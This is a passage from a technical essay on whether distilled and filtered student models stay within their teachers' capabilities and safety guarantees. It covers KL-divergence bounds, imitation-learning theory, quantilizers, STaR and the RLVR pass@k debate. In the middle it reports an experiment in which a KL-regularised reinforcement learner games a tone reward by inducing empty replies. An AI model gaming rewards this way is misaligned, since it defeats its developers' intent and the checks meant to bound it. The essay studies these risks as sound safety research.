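| 1% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 in a million | 2.0% | 0.29% |

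In the last row, the student may show the behavior 20,000 times as often as its teacher, or 2,900 times as often under reverse KL. To guarantee at most twice the teacher's rate, the developer would have to bring the divergence below about 0.0000004 nats.

Rare events also affect the capability envelope once a model gets many attempts. Suppose a teacher solves a task once in a million attempts and its student solves it 2% of the time. Their single-attempt success rates differ by only about two percentage points, but the teacher's pass@64, its chance of solving the task at least once in 64 attempts, is 0.006%, while the student's is 73%.

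The figure of 0.02 is an average over prompts. A student could match its teacher perfectly on 999 of 1,000 prompts and diverge by 20 nats on the other one, which is enough for it to behave completely differently on that prompt.

These are worst cases. A student's errors come mostly from limited data and limited size, and nothing in distillation steers them towards the one event that a developer fears. Little steers them away from it, either. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, derived the update that on-policy distillation applies to a token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability. For the reverse-KL objective, the gradient for token $j$ is

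$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = P_j\,(\ell_j - \bar{\ell}),$$

where $P_j$ is the student's probability for the token, $\ell_j$ is the logarithm of that probability divided by the teacher's, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the student's choices. Because of the factor $P_j$, the teacher can amplify a continuation that the student already half favours, but can do little in one step to introduce a new one. By the same formula, a bad token with a probability of one in a million gets almost no correction, even if the teacher would never write it.

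### Errors over long tasks

The divergence between two models over a whole task is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Fifty responses at 0.02 nats each therefore add up to 1 nat, at which Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the probability of any outcome to 0.71. At a hundred responses the limit reaches 1, which any two models satisfy.

In an older analysis that counts mistakes instead, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the imitator's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. This is the worst-case result behind Song and Zheng's warning. Suppose the student errs on one decision in a thousand when it is in positions the teacher would have reached. In a task of 100 decisions, its chance of leaving the teacher's path is at most about 10%. If it gets everything wrong after that, it makes up to 100 errors,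 so the expected number is up to 10, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents DAgger, the best-known remedy. The student acts, the expert shows what it would have done in each position the student reached, and the student trains on the growing collection of corrections. The tests included steering a kart in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

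Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate DAgger's guarantee that its shortfall grows at most in proportion to $\mu H$. Here $H$ is the length of the task and $\mu$ is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When errors are easy to undo, the bound is linear in $H$. If one wrong action can ruin everything, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again.

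The main result of Foster and colleagues is that plain imitation does better than its reputation when it uses the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss of sequence-level distillation. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same position, and a student that uses one set of parameters throughout, they bound the shortfall by a multiple of

$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward for the task, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. $H$ does not appear explicitly, but if every step can earn one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the growth is linear in $H$. The analysis treats each complete demonstration as one unit. A policy that usually departs from the expert at some step gives many complete demonstrations a low probability, so training rules it out, however small its error rate per step.

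Their experimental results are consistent with this. On a simulated walking robot, the imitator's shortfall did not depend on the length of the task, and on an Atari game it shrank slightly as the task got longer. In simplified language-generation experiments, length made little difference overall, though the results were less clean.

The bound applies to any reward function, including one that rewards failure. It therefore limits how far the student's average performance can fall below the teacher's and also how far it can rise above it, which is the limit a bounded step requires. But language models usually sample their answers, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for experts that choose at random. They recover linear growth under a condition similar to recoverability.

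They also assume that the expert is among the policies the student could learn. A network that copies another network of the same design meets this assumption. A network that copies an amplified system may not, because a single pass may be unable to compute what many copies produced over hours of work. The assumption is therefore less secure when amplification makes the teacher more useful. AlphaGo Zero's network probably did not meet it, since the network stayed far weaker than its own search.

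Compounding errors help limit the student's capability, because a student that has drifted from its teacher's behavior is more likely to be failing at the task than excelling at it.

### An imitator that asks for help

Rare events are easier to control if the student may decline to act. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the demonstrator (in distillation, the teacher). It starts from prior weights and updates them as it observes the demonstrator's choices. At each step it uses only the leading candidates, those whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all candidates ranked equal or higher. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any leading candidate. When the leading candidates disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and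 with the leftover probability $\theta$ the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

The true demonstrator stays among the leading candidates for the whole run with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. While it does, the imitator's probability of taking an action $a$ cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability $\pi(a)$. Including the decisions the demonstrator makes itself, $a$ occurs with probability at most $(1 + \theta)\,\pi(a)$, so an action the demonstrator would never take never happens under this condition. Classical distillation does not guarantee this, because a student with a small divergence in the classical direction can still take such an action 2% of the time.

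Over a long run these factors multiply, so the guarantee depends on the imitator querying the demonstrator less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is finite. They use this to bound the probability of any bad event, and the bound approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero.

In their toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly no longer fit. The imitator started with about half a million candidate demonstrators. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

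The proven limit is much weaker than this performance suggests. With two possible actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true demonstrator, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a run of 100 steps, the published formula gives a limit below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $10^{-7400}$. Multiplying the per-step factors gives a tighter limit over such a short run, but can still allow an event's probability to rise by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The theorem therefore shows that very unlikely events stay unlikely, but it doesn't give a number that a developer could use in a safety case.

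The theorem also assumes that the list of candidates contains the true demonstrator, that $\alpha$ is smaller than the demonstrator's prior weight, and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. In some respects, the method is better suited to distillation than to imitating people. A teacher model is available at any hour, and a list of all networks with its architecture includes it. But if the teacher has a billion parameters of 16 bits each and the prior gives all such networks equal weight, the teacher's prior weight is $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. Every request for help also requires running the teacher, and if the teacher is a large amplified system, it was distilled because running it takes so much compute.

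### Optimising on top of an imitation

Developers seldom stop at imitation. They often follow it with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to keep the model near the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying near a learned imitator does not keep a model near the demonstrator.

Part of the reason is that small KL divergences, unlike short distances, do not always add up to a small total. Suppose the teacher never takes a certain action, and the student takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches the teacher. The classical (forward) KL divergence from teacher to student is only about 0.01 nats. If reinforcement learning then produces a third model that behaves exactly like the student, its divergence from the student is zero, but its reverse KL divergence from the teacher is infinite because it sometimes takes an action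 to which the teacher gives zero probability.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours those with short programs. One such hypothesis is that the demonstrator will act as it always has until some unprecedented event, and will then maximise the reward. Past data cannot count against this hypothesis, since the event hasn't occurred. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the hypothesis needs only a slightly longer program than the true one, so the imitator must give it appreciable weight. A reinforcement learner can exploit that weight by following a nearly reward-maximising policy after the event, with only a small total divergence from the imitator, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way. More demonstrations hardly help, because the safe limit on divergence grows more slowly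 than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The experiment used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, as both the imitator and the environment. A reinforcement learner wrote a schoolteacher's lines in a conversation and earned reward when the pupil's replies, which Mixtral wrote, had a positive tone. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, over which the learner could diverge from the imitator by a total of 10 or 20 nats. The learner found that an empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a 20-nat limit, it used much of the allowed divergence early on to establish mutual silence, after which staying silent added almost none. With a 10-nat limit, it only partly established this silence. An automatic judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the original model's schoolteacher to the 20-nat one in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat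 one in 84.7%.

With a budget of $B$ nats, the learner can make an event certain even if the imitator gives it a probability of only $e^{-B}$. For 10 nats, that probability is about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like those in the transcripts. If they are right, the learner was further from real human conversation than from the imitator's model of it.

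The theorem's imitator is an idealisation that no computer can run, and the experiment did not test the claim that high-reward policies tend to be simple. The budgets were also loose, at 500 and 1,000 times the 0.02 nats of the earlier example. With 0.02 nats, an optimiser could raise a one-in-a-million event only to 0.29%. A sufficiently small stage of reinforcement learning is therefore still limited, but relative to the student, with whatever departures from the teacher the student already has. Pure distillation contains no reward to exploit, and the result bears on it only when somebody optimises afterwards. (Selecting the best of a teacher's outputs for training is also optimisation, and needs a bound of its own.)

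Replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation makes things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximising actions then become more likely, even when the imitation is perfect. They propose instead replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that asks for help, because a KL limit relative to the cautious imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. Nobody has yet found a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator with a large language model, so the proposal has no experimental support.

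### Whether exact imitation asks too much

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a human has the same alignment as that human, and calls this the most interesting idea in Christiano's plan. He gives the example of asking for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to test whether the program solves them, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would not add hidden behavior like this, so nobody would have to detect it.

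He then asks how quickly this protection weakens as the imitation gets worse, and his answer depends on the kind of error. If the imitator were "exactly like Paul Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber", and this were known for sure, he would consider the guarantee pretty good. If all we know is that a human judge can't tell the imitator from a human, he thinks the guarantee is gone, because anything the judge can't detect may have changed.

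The safety argument for distillation depends on the student being slightly less capable than its teacher and otherwise the same. No distillation loss targets this outcome. KL divergence measures differences in probability, so it penalizes an overlooked step in a proof and a hidden transmitter equally if they shift the probabilities by the same amount. Whether students tend to lose ability before they lose good conduct is an empirical question.

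Yudkowsky's other objection is that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. He argues that it would be harder to build a program that plays Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than to build one that beats him. To imitate a pocket calculator, a person needs all of the calculator's abilities on top of their own. AlphaGo Zero offers some support for this, since it soon outplayed the network trained on human games, while that network still failed to predict nearly half of the professionals' moves. Yudkowsky concludes that a system able to imitate people exactly would already be dangerously capable, and that its makers would need some other way to trust it.

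Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said that his plan did not depend on it. He expects the imitators to make many mistakes but not to optimise for anything harmful, and a smarter overseer, built by amplification, would examine their actions. He has also argued against mimicry as a training method, mainly for cases where the model to be imitated is itself an amplified agent. So the two disagree more about whether a much cruder imitator can be incompetent without being dangerous than about exact imitation.

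Yudkowsky later extended the objection to language models that predict text. A writer can choose two large prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the two primes. Predicting the primes from the product means factoring it, which the writer never had to do. Predicting a text can therefore require more ability than writing it.

This objection is much weaker when one language model imitates another. The teacher computes its probability for each token from the text so far, so matching those probabilities never requires more than the teacher did at that point. If the teacher is a copy of the student's starting model, some set of parameters certainly lets the student imitate it perfectly. But the objection returns if the amplified system reasoned at length or used a tool and the developer kept only its final answers. The student then has to predict in a few steps what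 took the teacher many, or guess at information it never received. The developer can reduce this problem by including the teacher's reasoning and tool results in the training data.

Limiting what a student writes does not necessarily limit what it can compute. A chess master who learned to reproduce a beginner's games, blunders included, would still be a master. Similarly, a student whose output probabilities exactly match its teacher's may have a capability that its training never required and that further training could bring out. The obvious concern is a student that starts with more knowledge than its teacher.

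### How far students fall short

In practice, students mostly fall short of their teachers, often by a wide margin. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for a student's loss on text based on its size, the amount of data it trains on, and its teacher's loss. In this formula, as the student's size and data grow without limit, its loss approaches the teacher's. The researchers required the formula to have this property before fitting it, so it is not a measured ceiling. The property also applies only in the limit, so a finite student could in principle have a lower loss than its teacher.

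The formula also includes the capacity gap that Song and Zheng report, in which a teacher that is too strong produces a weaker student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had already looked for a rule for the best teacher size for a given student size, using students pruned from their teachers. Lu and Liu found a similar reversal in pretraining with teachers that were larger or trained for longer.

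Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, show how little of a teacher's strength can pass to a student. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on school mathematics problems with teachers of three sizes, using either the hardest or the easiest fifth of the training problems. The teachers' scores below are for those subsets and the students' are for the full test set, so the trends are easier to compare than the levels.

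| Teacher's size (parameters) | Teacher on hard problems | Student trained on hard problems | Teacher on easy problems | Student trained on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61.1% | 39.4% | 85.5% | 41.8% |
| 3 billion | 82.3% | 42.0% | 92.8% | 44.0% |
| 7 billion | 90.6% | 42.4% | 96.7% | 43.2% |

On the hard problems, the teacher improved by almost 30 points and the student improved by three. On the easy problems, the middle teacher produced the best student.

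This may be partly because much of a teacher's influence has little to do with getting answers right. Armandpour and colleagues sampled between 45,000 and 200,000 continuations per question to estimate which next tokens led students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to correct answers. They compared the direction of the distillation update with the direction that would raise the success rate fastest, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. For the smaller student on a reading-comprehension test, agreement averaged 0.044 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.011 on those that ended in a right one. Some disagreements between teacher and student were about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

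A student's shortfall can also be temporary. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, trained students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical solutions from two much larger teachers. For each question, they used either the solution to which the untrained student assigned the highest probability (the familiar one) or the lowest (the unfamiliar one). After one pass through the data, familiar solutions gave better results on nearly every benchmark at every size. After five passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter student still did better with familiar solutions, scoring 57.6% against 44.4% on a standard mathematics test. When trained on unfamiliar ones, it tended to repeat itself instead of reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter student, however, now did better with unfamiliar solutions on nine of ten benchmarks. Its advantages were small, sometimes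 a single problem, and each score was the best of 20 saved versions of the model. Still, a developer who measured the larger student after one pass would have underestimated how much it could learn from its teachers.

The student's design affects the gap too. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained students of 0.4 billion parameters with teachers of 0.8 to 3.9 billion, weighting ordinary text and the teacher's probabilities equally. The largest teacher had a loss of 0.702 bits per byte (lower is better). An ordinary student had a loss of 0.896 without a teacher, 0.871 with either of two medium-sized teachers, and 0.873 with the largest.

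Huang and colleagues then changed the student so that its final internal state for each token fed into its computation for the next, which added 3.2% to its parameters. With the largest teacher, this student scored 0.851, or 0.836 with an extra step of silent computation per token. The reversal disappeared, though they do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Some of the improvement came from the design alone, since the modified student scored 0.877 with no teacher. Together, the two changes closed about a fifth of the ordinary student's gap to the largest teacher. A developer who had treated that gap as a safety margin would have lost part of it, and checking the teacher would not have revealed the loss because the teacher had not changed.

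## Filtering: training only on the teacher's best outputs

A student that copies everything its teacher writes also copies the teacher's mistakes. To avoid this, a developer can draw many outputs from the teacher for each task and filter them with, for example, software tests, a proof checker, a list of known answers or another model acting as judge. The developer then trains the student only on the outputs that pass, using the ordinary next-token loss. Engineers call this rejection sampling. In a related method, best-of-$n$ sampling, the developer draws $n$ outputs per task and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

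Suppose the teacher repairs a certain software fault in 20% of its attempts. The developer samples 100 attempts and trains the student only on the 20 or so that pass the tests. A student that learns this data perfectly will repair the fault on its first attempt every time, without writing anything the teacher couldn't have written. If each model gets one attempt, the second premise of the safety argument is false, as the developer intended.

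A weaker premise may still hold, namely that the student is no more likely to succeed in one attempt than the teacher is to succeed at least once in many. This is easy to prove for best-of-n. The selected output can be correct only if at least one of the $n$ draws was correct, so a student that copies the selected outputs exactly has a pass@1 no higher than the teacher's pass@n.

### How far a filter can shift the teacher's outputs

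There is also a limit on how much likelier filtering can make any particular behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ be the probability that the filter accepts output $y$ on task $x$. The acceptance rate, the share of the teacher's outputs that get through, is

$$a(x) = \sum_y P_T(y \mid x)\, g(x,y),$$

and the accepted outputs follow the distribution

$$P_F(y \mid x) = \frac{P_T(y \mid x)\, g(x,y)}{a(x)} \;\le\; \frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{a(x)}.$$

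The inequality holds because $g$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Summing it over any set of outputs gives the same limit for any event. If the student learns $P_F$ exactly, no event is more than $1/a$ times as likely as it was under the teacher. In the repair example $a$ is 0.2, so the limit is a factor of five. Working repairs reach this limit, going from 20% to 100%. A hidden flaw that the teacher writes once in a million repairs can appear at most five times in a million of the student's.

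Best-of-$n$ selection multiplies the probability of an event by at most $n$. If the teacher produces the event with probability $t$ on each draw, the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ draws is at most $nt$, and the developer can select only from those draws. The bound holds even if the scoring favours the event.

These limits are much stronger than a limit on KL divergence. If a yes-or-no filter accepts one output in 64, the filtered distribution has a reverse KL divergence from the teacher of $\log 64$, or about 4.2 nats. A developer who knew only that figure could not rule out the probability of a one-in-a-million event rising to 35%. The ratio limit keeps that probability to at most 64 in a million.

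A real student learns the filtered distribution only approximately, so it also makes the copying errors of ordinary distillation. The bound also has to use the acceptance rate for the specific task. If a filter accepts 99% of outputs on half the tasks and 1% on the other half, the average rate of 50% suggests a factor of two, but the factor on the harder half is 100. The bound is therefore loosest on the tasks where the student stands to gain most, which are also where the developer most needs a tight bound.

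Filtering within an output can also lose the bound. Choosing the better of two continuations looks mild at each stage, but over 20 stages the factors of two can compound to $2^{20}$, about a million. Nobody has run the filter on tasks outside the training data. On those tasks the student generalises from the tasks it was trained on, and the bound applies only if its behaviour resembles what a filtered teacher would have done.

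### Quantilizers

The same arithmetic appears in a proposal for limiting how hard an AI system pursues its goal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers". The work addresses the problem that a utility function may omit things its designers care about. In the announcement's example, a system built to make money on the stock market does not account for whether it causes a crash.

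A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people would take in the same position. It ranks them by utility and picks at random from the top share $q$. With $q = 0.01$, it takes a random action from the best 1%. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any harm $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

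The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know what the harm is or write it into the utility function. Rejection sampling gives the same guarantee, with the teacher as the base distribution and $a$ in place of $q$. Best-of-n behaves much like a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

The guarantee limits the student's rate of harm to a multiple of the teacher's, so it is only as good as the check on the teacher. If testers examine 10,000 of the teacher's outputs and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the teacher misbehaves in fewer than about 0.03% of outputs. With a filter that keeps one output in 64, the limit for the student rises to about 2%. Bringing it back to 0.03% would take about 640,000 clean teacher outputs. Examining the accepted outputs instead takes fewer checks, since 10,000 clean ones give the 0.03% limit directly for the tasks in the training data. Neither method can rule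 out a harm so severe that even the lowest measurable rate would be unacceptable.

### The filter as a source of capability

A teacher that guesses the six-digit code of a safe at random is right once in a million attempts. If a developer uses the lock as the filter and trains a student on the guess that opens it, the student learns the code. The ratio bound holds, but when $a$ is one in a million, it allows the student to be right every time. The information about which code is correct came from the lock, since the teacher was no more likely to guess that code than any other.

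Test suites, proof checkers and answer keys contribute in the same way, though usually less. A yes-or-no filter with acceptance rate $a$ adds $\log_2(1/a)$ bits of selection to each output it accepts. That is 2.3 bits at an acceptance rate of 20%, 6 bits at one in 64 and 20 bits for the lock. The student's capability envelope therefore has to fit within that of the amplified teacher, which consists of the model, the number of samples and the filter.

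The check also has to cover the filter's errors. Let $p$ be the teacher's success rate, $h$ the share of right answers that the filter passes and $e$ the share of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,e}.$$

If the teacher is right 20% of the time and the filter passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then 18% of all outputs are right and pass, and 4% are wrong and pass. About 82% of the resulting training data ($0.18/0.22$) is therefore correct. The filter raises the odds of a right answer from 1 to 4 to 4.5 to 1, because it multiplies them by the ratio of the two pass rates, $h/e = 18$. A filter that passes right and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

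The same filter does much worse on harder tasks.

| Teacher's success rate | Acceptance rate | Accepted answers that are right | Largest increase in any behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 82% | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% | 11 times |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% | 17 times |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 20 times |

By the last row, nearly all the training data is wrong. This is reassuring in one respect, because it means a mediocre filter cannot turn a very weak teacher into a strong student. But filtering also increases the share of errors that the filter can't detect. In the first row, wrong answers that pass the filter rise from 4% of the teacher's outputs to 18% of the training data, the full factor of 4.5. If the filter always scores the same output the same way, a student that perfectly imitates this data will score 100% when the developer tests it with that filter, though only 82% of its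 answers will be right. The developer needs a second, independent test to see the difference.

### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to reasoning. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and one of their tests was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life. They showed the model ten worked examples, had it write out its reasoning and an answer to each of 9,741 training questions, and kept the attempts whose final answer matched the answer key. They then trained the original model on those attempts, used the trained model to generate new attempts, and repeated this until the score stopped improving.

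Before STaR training, the model scored 36.6% when it reasoned before answering. Afterward it scored 68.8%, while the same model trained to answer directly scored 60.0%. On grade-school math problems, the score rose from 3.1% to 10.1%. The filter supplied outside information because people had written the answer keys, but nobody wrote reasoning for the individual training questions.

Checking only the final answer lets some bad reasoning through, because a random guess on a five-choice question is right one time in five. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the rest. It will score 36%, close to GPT-J's starting point, and only 56% of its accepted attempts will contain sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found bad reasoning behind some correct answers. When they made sampling more random to collect more solutions, right answers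 from wrong reasoning became more common and the trained models were consistently worse. But when 20 crowdworkers compared explanations for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. So training seems to have improved the reasoning somewhat, as well as the answers.

One of their additions removes the bound. Under the plain procedure, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, so for those problems they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had produced it without help. An explanation that is likely when the model has the answer may be extremely unlikely when it doesn't, and no acceptance rate limits the ratio between the two probabilities. In one round with hints,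 accuracy on two-digit addition went from under 1% to 32%. The final score rose to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, but only to 10.7% on the mathematics problems. A developer who uses hints has to count the model with the hints as the teacher.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the method to larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Their version, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per problem, keeps those that pass an automatic check and retrains the original model on them. They trained on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. They left out the hints, which in preliminary experiments had substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

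Models trained on their own filtered solutions improved more than models trained on solutions written by people. This may have been because the model could produce several passing solutions to each problem, in a style close to its usual output, rather than because its solutions were better mathematics. Most of the benefit came in the first couple of rounds, and Singh and colleagues suspected that later rounds overfit to the small set of problems. They also reported improvements in pass@k.

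### A model as its own filter

Some methods let the model judge its own outputs instead of using an answer key or test suite. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) begins with the question of why this should help, given that training a model on its own outputs cannot create information the model lacks.

They answer that a model may contain good responses that it seldom produces. Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that response has a probability of 40%. The most probable complete response therefore starts with B, but a program that picks the most likely token at each step will start with A and never find it. The model can easily score a given response,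 but finding the highest-scoring one can be very hard. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for moving the model towards the responses it scores highest.

In their simplest version the score is the model's own log-probability for the whole response. The developer draws $N$ responses per prompt, keeps the most probable and trains on it. How many samples this takes depends on what they call the coverage coefficient,

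$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{P(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $P$ is the original model and $y^\star(x)$ is its most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. They prove that in the worst case any method that only draws and scores samples needs a number of them at least proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$, and that best-of-n training comes close to this minimum. The coefficient is the average of $1/a$ for a filter that accepts only the best response, so the same quantity limits both how far filtering can move the model and how cheaply the developer can move it there.

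Methods that deliberately explore can exceed this limit. For a simplified class of models, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples such a method needs depends on the complexity of the class, not on $C_{\text{cov}}$, which can be exponentially larger. A developer who relies on an output's rarity to keep it out of the student should therefore know whether training only filters samples or also explores.

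In the experiments, choosing the response with the highest log-probability under the model from 50 samples beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. After training on the selected responses, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on competition mathematics by about 19% relative to its results when always choosing the most likely token. It also improved by 12% on a set of logic questions and by 2% on grade-school mathematics. Mistral-7B improved by about 9% on competition mathematics, with a wide margin of error. These are favourable cases, since the researchers trained only the combinations that had looked promising with best-of-50 selection. On some others, more samples made the results worse, either because the model's confidence was a poor indicator of correctness or because selection favoured short answers with too little reasoning.

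Self-filtering is the easiest kind of filtering to account for in the safety argument, because a developer can test the exact amplified teacher being used. That teacher is the checked model, run $N$ times and then used to select among its own outputs.

### Whether training against a verifier goes beyond pass@k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is outcome-based reinforcement learning in which an automatic verifier assigns the score. It is like a continuous version of STaR, because each new batch of outputs comes from the updated model. There is therefore no fixed teacher whose acceptance rate would bound the result. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed over whether RLVR still stays within the pass@k of the base model, meaning the model before RLVR.

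In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. One run on a 7-billion-parameter model shows this pattern developing during training.

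| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which were among the 23. On a set of programming problems, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model could not. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach. By contrast, a model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if new ability comes from the teacher.

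Ideal filtering would not lower pass@256, because it would raise every success rate above zero to 100%. A plausible cause of the observed decline is that training makes one way of answering more likely across all problems, including those that only a rarer way would have solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting such rare correct answers during training, and finds that most of the benefit comes from not losing problems that the base model could solve. Its evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats every gain in pass@1 as requiring a loss in pass@k. But the losses that Yue and colleagues measured were mostly small, and one of the six training algorithms they compared raised pass@256 on new problems from 69.1% to 69.7%.

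Part of the dispute is about measurement, because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that RLVR then improves results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning on the hardest problems. On the AIME problems they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. Those samples are tiny, but guessing cannot explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

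Other replies look for problems that only the trained model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that a non-trivial fraction became solvable during ordinary RLVR. The total number of solvable problems did not reveal this gain because the model was losing the ability to solve others at the same time. Some of the gain may be partly due to luck, since a model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and might succeed in a second batch. But when training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which luck is less likely to explain.

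*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR learns little from a problem when every attempt fails, but argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can provide the missing training signal. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training kept the trained model ahead of the base model. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) mostly agrees with Yue and colleagues about current methods, but notes an argument that the ceiling appears only in fields where the base model was already well trained.

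The evidence supports the ceiling as a rough rule for open models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would break it. A ceiling without exceptions would suit the safety argument well, because a developer could measure the base model's pass@k and use it as the upper limit of the step. But total pass@k can fall even when a model gains new abilities, as the overtraining experiments show, so a safety check has to compare the two models problem by problem.

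*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to expect gains on long chains of reasoning, where the success probabilities of the steps multiply. If a teacher gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@64 is about 6%. Filtering on single steps might raise the success rate of each step to 95%. The student would then complete the chain on its first attempt 60% of the time. Success on each step would be only 1.9 times as likely as before, which is within the bound for a filter that accepts half the teacher's outputs, but success on the whole chain would be about 600 times as likely.

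## How a student improves on its teacher by averaging and combining

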